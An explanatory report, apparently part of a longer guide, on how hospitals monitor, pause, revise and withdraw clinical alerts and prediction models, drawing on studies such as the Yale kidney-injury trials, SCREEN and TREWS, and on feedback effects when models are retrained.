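The chart of shares first signals in the second week. The chart of alert numbers signals a week later, because the number of patients was falling so fast that it hid the change in the total. Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth week, so a chart might have given its committee a week or two of warning. But these figures combine 24 hospitals. Numbers from a single hospital vary more, so its limits would be wider and the signal might come later. Eight weeks is also a short baseline.

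The lower limit catches silent failures. The lead alert should have appeared about 208 times a day, so a daily chart would have given a signal soon after it stopped. But a slow decline like that of the amiodarone alert can stay within the limits for months. A common extra rule catches such declines by treating eight points in a row on the same side of the baseline as a signal. This works only if the baseline stays fixed, because a baseline that moves with recent data will follow the decline.

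Too many charts can themselves cause alert fatigue. If daily alert counts follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of normal days will fall outside the limits. A hospital with daily charts for 201 alerts would then get about 200 signals a year by chance. It could reserve daily charts for alerts whose failure could hurt someone within hours, and check the rest weekly.

The person who investigates a signal should usually check first for technical causes, such as a recent upgrade, a changed code or a missing input, because these are the quickest to confirm. They should then check whether the hospital's patients or routines have changed. If neither explains the signal, someone should read the records of a sample of alerted patients. A chart of alert counts can't show whether the alerts are correct, so a faulty model that flags the wrong patients will never give a signal if it flags the same number every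 day.

### What monitoring involved at Mayo Clinic

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes two years of monitoring Control Tower, a model that scores all inpatients at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota for their need for palliative care.

The team couldn't measure the model's accuracy because it had no data on outcomes. It had planned to record which patients later received palliative care, but other work took priority. Instead, it compared recent scores and the model's 126 inputs with the training data. This comparison can show that the scores or inputs have changed, but not whether the predictions have become less accurate.

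Most of the errors came from ordinary computer problems. The database that supplied the model was unavailable for several hours each night, and an upgrade of Epic's record system caused model errors. In one case, the team saw a gradual fall in troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart, because the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that the model didn't recognise. The team linked the new code to the old input and didn't need to retrain the model.

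Team members could also disagree about how much change mattered. Faust gives the example of a 5% shift in an input, which one person might ignore and another might want to act on at once. A statistical test doesn't settle the question, because at the 5% significance level used in the team's historical charts, about 6 of the 126 inputs would be flagged by chance even if nothing had changed. So the team also ranked inputs by their influence on the score, to deal with the most influential first.

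Four people took turns monitoring the model, each for a month at a time. They checked it on Mondays and Thursdays, which usually took five to ten minutes. A fault that began on a Thursday evening could go unnoticed until Monday. That delay may be acceptable for palliative care referrals, but it is too long for sepsis alerts, which need automatic checks at night and at weekends. Repairs also slowed during the pandemic, when Mayo furloughed some IT staff and fixes that had taken a day took up to a week.

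Mayo's system of colour-coded notices is a useful model for other hospitals. A yellow notice means the scores may be less reliable, for example because they are a day old, and clinicians can decide whether to use the tool. A red notice means they must not use it until the team has fixed a serious error, such as a completely missing input.

### How much evidence a pause needs

A hospital can pause an alert on weaker evidence than it needs to withdraw one, because it can reverse a mistaken pause. But restoring a useful alert doesn't undo any harm to patients who went without it, so a mistaken pause can do more harm the longer it lasts.

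On the hypothetical ward, which admits 1,000 patients in 100 days, staff who respond well to the alerts at the high threshold prevent 10 cases of deterioration, or one every ten days. A mistaken pause of three days would therefore lead to 0.3 additional cases on average, and a mistaken pause of three months to about nine. A few credible reports from nurses can thus justify a pause until the next working day, but the hospital needs better evidence each time it extends the pause.

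Pausing the alerts at Michigan probably did modest harm. In the validation study described earlier, the model flagged around four patients a week with sepsis whom staff were slow to treat. The harm may have been greater in April 2020, because overstretched staff are more likely to miss a patient who is getting worse. This risk is the best argument against pausing alerts in a crisis, and a reason to try smaller changes first if there is time. The hospital could remove repeat alerts, send alerts to a dedicated nurse or raise the threshold for a week. A higher threshold would still keep the alerts for the patients at greatest risk.

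The hospital should pause alerts immediately when they are plainly wrong, rather than make smaller changes. A mammogram reminder for a baby benefits nobody, and staff who have to click through dozens of such reminders may miss one that matters.

A silent failure needs a different response. If a sepsis model has stopped receiving blood results, turning off its few remaining alerts will do little good and may remove some correct ones. The greater danger is that staff will take the absence of an alert to mean that a patient is not at risk. The hospital should tell staff at once that the alert is unreliable and that they need to check patients in another way. It can then decide whether to keep the remaining alerts on until the fault is repaired.

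### An emergency rule

A committee that meets monthly can't respond to a problem at 2 a.m., so a hospital should decide in advance who may stop an alert and what happens next. The time limits below are suggestions, and a hospital should adapt them to the alert and its staffing.

The senior nurse or doctor on duty, and the model owner or a deputy on call, should each be able to pause an alert for a unit or the whole hospital without anyone else's approval. The rule should list the acceptable grounds: alerts that clearly contradict the records of several patients, more alerts than staff can answer safely, or a missing input that affects the scores. It should also protect anyone who pauses an alert in good faith but is wrong, or staff may wait too long to use this power.

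Everyone who normally receives the alert should know within an hour that it is off, including staff who start their shift later. An email isn't enough, so the hospital should put a notice where the alert or score usually appears. The rapid response team needs to know because it may get more calls from worried nurses and fewer from the software. The committee's chair, the hospital's patient safety lead and the vendor should hear the same day. If nurses reported the problem, the hospital should tell them what it did in response, as Finlayson and colleagues recommend, so that they keep reporting.

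Another check must replace the alerts as soon as the pause begins. If the model still works but produces too many alerts, it can run silently while one nurse reviews the patients with the highest scores a few times a day. If the scores are wrong, ward staff can calculate an early warning score by hand. The substitute must take less time than the alerts did, because nurses who were overloaded by alerts will still be overloaded if the hospital asks them for an extra round of observations every hour.

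The model owner and a clinician from outside the affected unit should review the pause within 72 hours. They can end it, replace it with a smaller change or extend it for up to two weeks, during which the committee should hold an extra meeting. If nobody has made a decision by the deadline, the matter should go to the chief medical officer, because restarting the alert automatically could bring back a dangerous fault, and leaving it off would amount to withdrawing it without approval.

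The test for restarting depends on why the alerts stopped. After a technical fault, the team should run the repaired software on stored records from the days of the failure. It should also use made-up patients to check that the alert appears when it should and not otherwise. The amiodarone failure was discovered when an alert didn't appear for several such test patients, so routine checks could have caught it years earlier.

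After a surge in alerts, the model should run silently for a week, and the hospital should check that staff could have answered the alerts on the busiest shifts. Clinicians should also review a random sample of perhaps 50 silent alerts. If 12 are correct, the estimated positive predictive value is 24%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 38%. A sample this size is large enough to detect a drop from 25% to 5%, but could easily be too small to detect a drop to 18%. In a pandemic, the reviewers would first have to agree on whether severe COVID-19 counts as sepsis.

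The hospital shouldn't wait for alert numbers to return to their old baseline. If its patients are still sicker than before, a model that works properly will produce more alerts. The hospital then needs either a new threshold or enough staff to answer the alerts, and the control chart needs a new baseline.

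## What evidence justifies revising or withdrawing an alert for good?

After pausing an alert, a hospital still has to decide whether the alert is worth having. To decide, the hospital needs to know whether the predictions are accurate, whether staff respond to the alerts, and whether patients fare better as a result. An alert can fail on any of the three, and fixing one failure may not fix another.

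On the hypothetical ward, 50 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, and the alert at the high threshold flags 25 of them. If staff act on 15 of those alerts and treatment prevents deterioration in 40% of the patients they treat, the alert leads to 6 fewer patients deteriorating per 1,000.

| | Patients found | Patients staff act on | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present alert | 25 | 15 | 6 |
| Better model, same response rate | 40 | 24 | 9 or 10 |
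| Same model, response to every true alert | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Better model and full response, but no effective treatment | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In this case, improving the model and improving the response to its alerts help about equally, so the hospital could choose the cheaper option. If no treatment works, neither improvement is worth paying for, but a hospital that measured only accuracy and response would still rate the alert as excellent.

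### An accurate alert that did not help

A trial at six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System came close to the situation in the last row. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function, which causes no symptoms and is often missed by staff. The alert used a rule rather than a prediction, and appeared when creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, had risen by a set amount within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the past week.

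The record system randomly assigned 6,030 patients to an alert or to usual care. In the alert group, a message popped up for any doctor, nurse practitioner or physician's assistant who opened the chart. In the usual care group, the software logged the alert but didn't show it.

The rule was almost always accurate because it is also the definition of the condition. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have it, all because of laboratory errors. The alerts changed what staff did only slightly. Staff recorded the kidney injury for 70% of patients with an alert and 63% of those without, and ordered a fluid drip within a day for 38% and 35%, respectively. They consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups.

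The alert did not improve patients' outcomes. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with an alert and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury. A more accurate model or a different threshold could not have fixed this, because kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, and the alert offered a list of tests but no advice about the particular patient. Wilson and colleagues concluded that their results are evidence against alerts that only provide information.

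*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no association between alerts and lower mortality. Kidney injury progressed less often in patients with alerts, but they received dialysis more often.

The Yale group then changed the alert to give doctors specific drugs to consider stopping. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) tested this version in patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse, as reported in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that the trial had more than 5,000 participants and that doctors who received the alert stopped significantly more of these drugs. Outcomes improved in one subgroup of patients. The new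 version therefore solved much of the problem of getting doctors to respond, but the evidence that it helps patients is still thin.

### When harm appears only in some hospitals

The most alarming result of the 2021 trial came from its two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients. Within 14 days, 59 patients with an alert had died (15.6%), compared with 33 in usual care (8.6%). If the alerts caused the difference, they led to one extra death for every 14 patients with an alert. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts than without, but chance could easily explain that.

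There are good reasons to take the deaths seriously. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap in a single planned comparison. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 but didn't eliminate the excess risk. The usual care group's death rate of 8.6% was not unusually low, since these hospitals had the same rate two years before the trial. Before alerts began at any site where harm later appeared, the researchers had already decided to compare hospitals.

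However, they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six, and someone who looks for a feature shared by the two with the worst results will often find one. The researchers also checked whether extra fluids, changes in medication, the kind of staff who received the alert or the number of other alerts could explain the deaths, and none did.

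According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2015 trial of kidney alerts found more dialysis among surgical ward patients. In the 2021 trial, however, alerts had much the same effect on surgical and medical patients. If harm appears in a different subgroup in each trial, it is more likely to be due to chance.

Wilson and colleagues say their result should only generate hypotheses, and that it is premature to attribute the harm to a hospital's non-teaching status. That is scientifically correct, but a hospital can act before anyone has proved harm. This alert had no overall benefit, so a small hospital that withdrew it would lose little and might avoid a serious risk. It could instead keep the alert as part of a new trial. If the alert had clearly reduced deaths overall, the same subgroup result would be a reason to collect more data at similar hospitals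 before withdrawing it there.

The trial's safety monitoring also had a weakness that hospital groups can avoid. An independent board reviewed the data four times but didn't separate the results by hospital. The two hospitals had only 13% of the patients, so many extra deaths there could leave the overall death rate almost unchanged. That rate was 8.9% in both trial groups.

### An alert that staff obeyed too well

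An alert can also do harm because staff follow it. A trial published in 2010 tested an alert meant to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. This alert, too, was based on a rule rather than a prediction.

The software used what Penn Medicine calls a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the existing procedure, which involved a pharmacist. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of alerts with the block and 14% of those without it.

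The block was very effective at getting the intended response, but the researchers ended the trial early because it delayed urgent treatment for four patients. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin. The block had produced 194 alerts, so about one in 50 led to a harmful delay.

The rule correctly detected the two drugs but could not identify patients who needed both. The obvious remedy is to keep the warning and make it easier to override, for example by letting the doctor proceed after choosing a reason. The evidence doesn't support withdrawing the warning altogether, because the block may also have prevented some bleeding.

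*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, mentions one other harmful case, in which surgical wound infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Almost all the other studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit. Studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so the true record is probably less favourable. A committee should therefore not treat a high response rate as proof that an alert is working.

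### Alerts that may save lives

The strongest evidence for sepsis alerts comes from SCREEN, a trial on 43 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between October 2019 and July 2021. Its alert followed a simple rule, appearing when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The alert first ran silently on all wards. It then became visible to one group of wards after another, in random order, until every ward had it (a stepped-wedge design).

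According to Critical Care Reviews, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the patients who triggered them on wards with visible alerts. Within 12 hours, 14% of these patients received intravenous fluids, compared with 7% of the patients who triggered silent alerts.

The effect on deaths is harder to interpret. Before adjustment, 3.2% of 29,442 patients died in hospital within 90 days with visible alerts, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 with silent ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and changes over time, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts, or about one fewer death for every 206 patients screened.

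*Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a doctor's article in Sensible Medicine, argues that hospitals should not change their systems because of this result. It calls the benefit tiny and objects that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later would count as a survivor. It also describes the raw figures as a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, although deaths were slightly more common with visible alerts.

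However, the raw comparison is biased against the alert. Every ward started with silent alerts and ended with visible ones, so more of the patients with visible alerts arrived during the pandemic. At admission, 11.8% of the visible-alert group had a COVID-19 diagnosis, compared with 5.2% of the silent-alert group, and more had weakened immune systems. Equal death rates in a sicker group could hide a real benefit. Adjustment is necessary, but the estimated benefit depends on how well the model separates the alert's effect from the pandemic's.

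Some outcomes were worse with visible alerts even after adjustment. The share of patients who had an emergency call for collapse rose from 0.6% to 1.0%, and the share who started dialysis rose from 3.6% to 4.5%. Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that can take hold after antibiotics, rose from 0.5% to 0.6%. A hospital that keeps a sepsis alert because of SCREEN should track these outcomes as well as deaths.

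The evidence for machine learning models comes from weaker study designs. The best-known example is TREWS, a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins University. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours.

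The study didn't randomize how quickly clinicians responded. They may have confirmed the alert sooner when the signs of infection were obvious or the ward was well staffed, and those patients might have done better anyway. The study also compares a prompt response with a late one or none. It has no comparison group without TREWS, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how many patients would die if it turned the tool off.

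Boussina and colleagues compared the care of patients before and after the launch of the COMPOSER model at the University of California San Diego. The study included 6,217 patients from two emergency departments between January 2021 and April 2023. Any other improvement in sepsis care during that period, or the easing of the pandemic, would make the alert look more effective than it was.

Study design can greatly affect how beneficial kidney alerts appear. Seven of ten non-randomised studies had reported better patient outcomes, but the three earlier randomised trials had suggested less benefit and even some harm. The favourable results for TREWS and COMPOSER might also shrink in a randomised trial.

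Such trials are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine learning alerts for sepsis, and only three measured effects on care or patients. One was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the other group. This shows that staff acted faster, but doesn't by itself show that more patients survived.

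| Alert | Rule or prediction | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, Yale | Rule | Patients assigned at random | No overall benefit, more deaths at two hospitals |
| Drug interaction, Philadelphia | Rule | Clinicians assigned at random | Large response, four harmful delays |
| Sepsis, SCREEN | Rule | Wards started in random order | Fewer deaths after adjustment, more dialysis and gut infections |
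| Sepsis, Thailand | Prediction | Groups assigned at random | Faster antibiotics |
| Sepsis, TREWS | Prediction | Quick response against slow or none | Fewer deaths with a quick response |

The randomised trials that measured harm all tested rules, so their results apply only partly to prediction models. A model may find patients earlier than a rule, but once the alert appears, the doctor faces the same choice about fluids and antibiotics. A hospital therefore has no reason to assume that prediction alerts avoid the harms seen with rules. It also can't cite SCREEN as proof that its model saves lives.

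### Are ignored alerts safe to remove?

Hospitals often have no outcome data for an alert, but they nearly always know how often staff override it, so they may consider removing the alerts that staff override most. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (2008), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues tested this idea in a Dutch hospital. They showed 18 doctors and six pharmacists the drug interaction alerts that clinicians overrode most often, and asked which ones the hospital could turn off for everyone without endangering patients.

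The clinicians disagreed about which alerts could be turned off, and the researchers doubted that several of the clinicians' reasons for suppressing alerts were safe. The disagreement is understandable because the doctors came from internal medicine, cardiology and surgery. A cardiologist may already know about an interaction between two heart drugs, while a surgeon who rarely prescribes them may need the warning.

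van der Sijs and colleagues suggested research into less drastic changes. A hospital could rewrite the text of an alert or show it only to specialties that need it. It could also replace the pop-up with a quieter notice, as long as staff measure the drug's level in the blood and it stays within limits.

The override rate also doesn't measure how many overrides were appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. They judged 68% of these 496 overrides appropriate, but the other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

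Those 158 alerts had no effect because the clinicians dismissed them. The fault was in the clinicians' response, and removing the alerts would have made that failure permanent. Clinicians across the practices accepted 40% of alerts, so removal would also have taken the warning away from colleagues who might have heeded it.

Sometimes staff override an alert because it comes at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder for doctors to check which medicines a patient takes at home. It appeared when doctors opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished, so they could not act on it. The reminder might serve its purpose if it appeared only after the pharmacist had finished.

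Some alerts should be removed. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* reviewed overrides and recommended 14 refinements but the removal of only four alerts. The researchers expected these changes to eliminate 32% of irrelevant alerts.

A high override rate is a reason to investigate an alert before deciding whether to withdraw it. Suppose staff override 95 of every 100 alerts from each of two tools. The five accepted alerts from the first tool lead to early treatment that prevents two patients from deteriorating. The five from the second lead to blood tests that a doctor had already ordered, so only the second tool is a candidate for withdrawal. Reviewers need to check whether the overrides were justified and whether the accepted alerts changed anything that mattered to patients.

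Staff may also accept a useless alert every time because accepting it takes one click, so a hospital that reviews only alerts with high override rates will never examine it.

### Retraining can make a model worse

When a model's ranking of patients deteriorates, retraining it on recent data can make it less accurate if staff have been acting on its alerts. The recent data then include patients who avoided the predicted outcome because staff intervened. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* describes a 2023 simulation of this problem that used data from 130,000 critical care admissions. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, so it raised more false alarms.

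Retraining can make a model underestimate risk if staff prevented some cases by acting on its alerts. In the hypothetical ward described earlier, if staff prevent 10 of the 25 cases expected among the 100 patients flagged at the high threshold, the records will contain only 15. A model retrained on these records would estimate such patients' risk at 15%, when their risk without an alert is 25%.

If the hospital alerts at a predicted risk of 20%, the retrained model no longer flags these patients. Staff get no prompt, so the 10 cases they used to prevent occur again. The hospital can lower the threshold to flag these patients again, but it will also flag others who were never in much danger. Recalibration can cause the same problem if it matches the predictions to rates that treatment has already lowered.

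A second model can cause similar problems. The researchers simulated the launch of a model that predicts kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict death on the resulting data. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When they launched both models at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

Before a hospital withdraws an alert, it should check which other models were trained on data from patients whose care the alert influenced. Suppose a kidney alert leads staff to protect patients' kidneys, and the hospital then trains a model to predict death using those patients' data. That model will link early kidney trouble to a lower risk of death than it carried before the alert. If the hospital later withdraws the alert, the risk will rise again and the model will underestimate it.

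These figures come from a simulation, and the size of the problem on a real ward depends on how often staff act on alerts and how well treatment works. If staff ignore the alerts, the model's predictions barely affect the data. Retraining may then be safe, but the ignored alerts are a more urgent problem.

According to ACP Internist, the researchers want developers to simulate each model's updating strategy at every site before using it, and to track how and when predictions influence decisions. If a hospital compares an old version of a model with a retrained one on recent outcomes, the retrained version has an unfair advantage, because it has learned to predict the results of treatment that the old version prompted. Records from before the first alert went live avoid this bias, but they may be out of date. If the retrained version does better on both sets, the case for adopting it is much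 stronger.

### Withdrawing an alert in stages

Withdrawing an alert also carries risk, because an alert with no proven benefit may still have one. There is little direct evidence on what happens to patients when a sepsis alert stops. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* reports that 32% of septic patients died in hospital in 2007, when staff were checking patients by hand for signs of infection under a surveillance protocol, and 38% in 2010, after the protocol had lapsed.

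This difference is weak evidence against withdrawing an alert, because it comes from only 59 patients in 2007 and 95 in 2010 and could be due to chance. In both years, 17% of patients died within 28 days. The study doesn't show that stopping the protocol caused deaths, but it is much too small to rule that out.

A randomised withdrawal gives better evidence. Researchers have done this with the fall-risk scores that nurses in many hospitals assign to each patient. *Interventions to reduce falls in hospitals* describes two trials in which hospitals dropped the scoring part of the assessment. In the first, nine hospital units stopped using the score at different times over ten months. In the second, researchers compared ten hospitals over three months. Falls did not increase in either trial, and staff in the first saved time.

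These results are encouraging for hospitals that want to retire old scores, but a sepsis model is harder to do without because it may flag a patient whom nobody is assessing. A nurse who scores fall risk, by contrast, has already assessed the patient and can take precautions without the score.

*Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* sets out a way to withdraw an existing service (usually called disinvestment) when nobody knows whether it works. It applies the method to bed and chair alarms, which sound when a patient at risk of falling tries to get up. *Bed alarms for the prevention of falls in hospitals* (Haines, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in 18 Melbourne wards. The researchers paired similar wards and randomly chose the month in which each pair would change. One ward in each pair then reduced its use of alarms, and the other stopped using them. Auditors checked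 three times a week that wards kept to the plan.

In this non-inferiority trial, the researchers decide in advance how large an increase in falls would be unacceptable, then test whether the true increase could be that large. This design suits withdrawal better than an ordinary trial does, because a small study that finds "no significant difference" may have missed a real increase in harm. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers can conclude that withdrawal is acceptable only if they have enough data to rule out an unacceptable increase.

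A hospital group could withdraw a sepsis alert in the same way. Wards would switch from visible to silent alerts in random order, so the group could compare patients with the same scores with and without a visible alert. Each hospital's results would need to be checked separately, which the safety board in the Yale trial didn't do. The group would also need to agree on a level of harm at which it would restore the alerts.

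Such a trial needs many patients. Suppose the alert on the hypothetical ward prevents deterioration in 10 of every 1,000 patients, lowering the rate from 5% to 4%. A simple trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. One ward, which admits 1,000 patients in 100 days, would take more than three and a half years to enroll them. Ten similar wards would take about four and a half months, or somewhat longer because patients on the same ward tend to resemble each other.

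A small hospital can't run this trial alone, but it could join a larger trial or rely on results from similar hospitals. If it withdraws the alert without a trial, it can still do so one ward at a time and keep the model running silently, so that it can at least check for flagged patients who were treated late.

### What hospitals have retired so far

Published examples of hospitals retiring AI tools offer little evidence about bedside alerts. *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, in Becker's Hospital Review, collects technology leaders' accounts of what they dropped. FMOL Health in Louisiana ended its contract for a billing tool before launch because the tool was much harder to set up than the vendor had claimed. City of Hope in California stopped using commercial AI for clinical documentation over concerns about security and privacy, and built its own.

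In the only example that involved advice about patients' care, Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual assistant meant to direct patients to the right kind of care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and nine times out of ten it recommended urgent or emergency care when another option would have suited the patient better. Low use and poor accuracy were enough to justify the decision without a trial of patient outcomes.

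John Muir Health in California piloted tools that had unexpected results, poor adoption or outcomes below projections, but it kept them because the vendors were improving them in response to feedback. Waiting for improvements is reasonable with a billing tool, but a sepsis alert exposes patients to false alarms and possible overtreatment in the meantime, so the hospital should set a deadline for the alert to improve.

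Hospitals that withdraw a bedside alert may replace it with another. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a 285-bed community hospital that had used a pop-up based on signs of inflammation and organ failure before it introduced TREWS. Replacement is easier to defend than removal because staff are never without an alert. But it doesn't show whether the old alert did any good, and if the hospital never tested that alert, nobody knows how well the new one must perform to be an improvement.

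### Matching the remedy to the finding

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists recalibration, a new threshold, a redesigned workflow, restricted use, suspension and withdrawal as possible responses to what monitoring reveals, but leaves the criteria for each to the institution. The table offers a starting point for those criteria. It applies once the hospital has ruled out a technical fault, such as a missing laboratory code, which it should simply repair.

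| Finding | What to check before acting | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model ranks patients well, but its predicted risks are too high or too low | Whether treatment prompted by alerts has lowered the observed rates | Recalibrate, then recheck the threshold |
| The model ranks patients well, but there are too many false alarms or missed cases | Net benefit and the number of alerts staff can answer | Move the threshold |
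| Alerts are correct, but staff override them or act late | Reasons for overrides, and who receives the alert and when | Change the workflow |
| Staff follow alerts even when a patient needs something else | Delays and overtreatment among patients whose staff complied | Change the workflow so that overriding is easier |
| The model ranks patients worse than it used to | Performance on records from before the alert went live as well as on recent ones | Retrain, and keep the old version |
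| The alert helps in some units or groups but fails or does harm in others | Whether the researchers planned the comparison and whether other studies agree | Restrict the alert to where it helps |
| Staff act on correct alerts, but patients do no better | Whether the study was large enough, and whether a more specific response could help | Redesign the response once, then withdraw if nothing improves |
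| There are credible signs of serious harm and no good evidence of benefit | Results for each hospital separately | Withdraw, or continue only within a trial |
| The model ranks patients little better than chance, even after retraining | Chart reviews of patients with and without alerts | Withdraw |
| A better tool now does the same job | Silent results from both tools on the same patients | Withdraw the old alert once the new one works |
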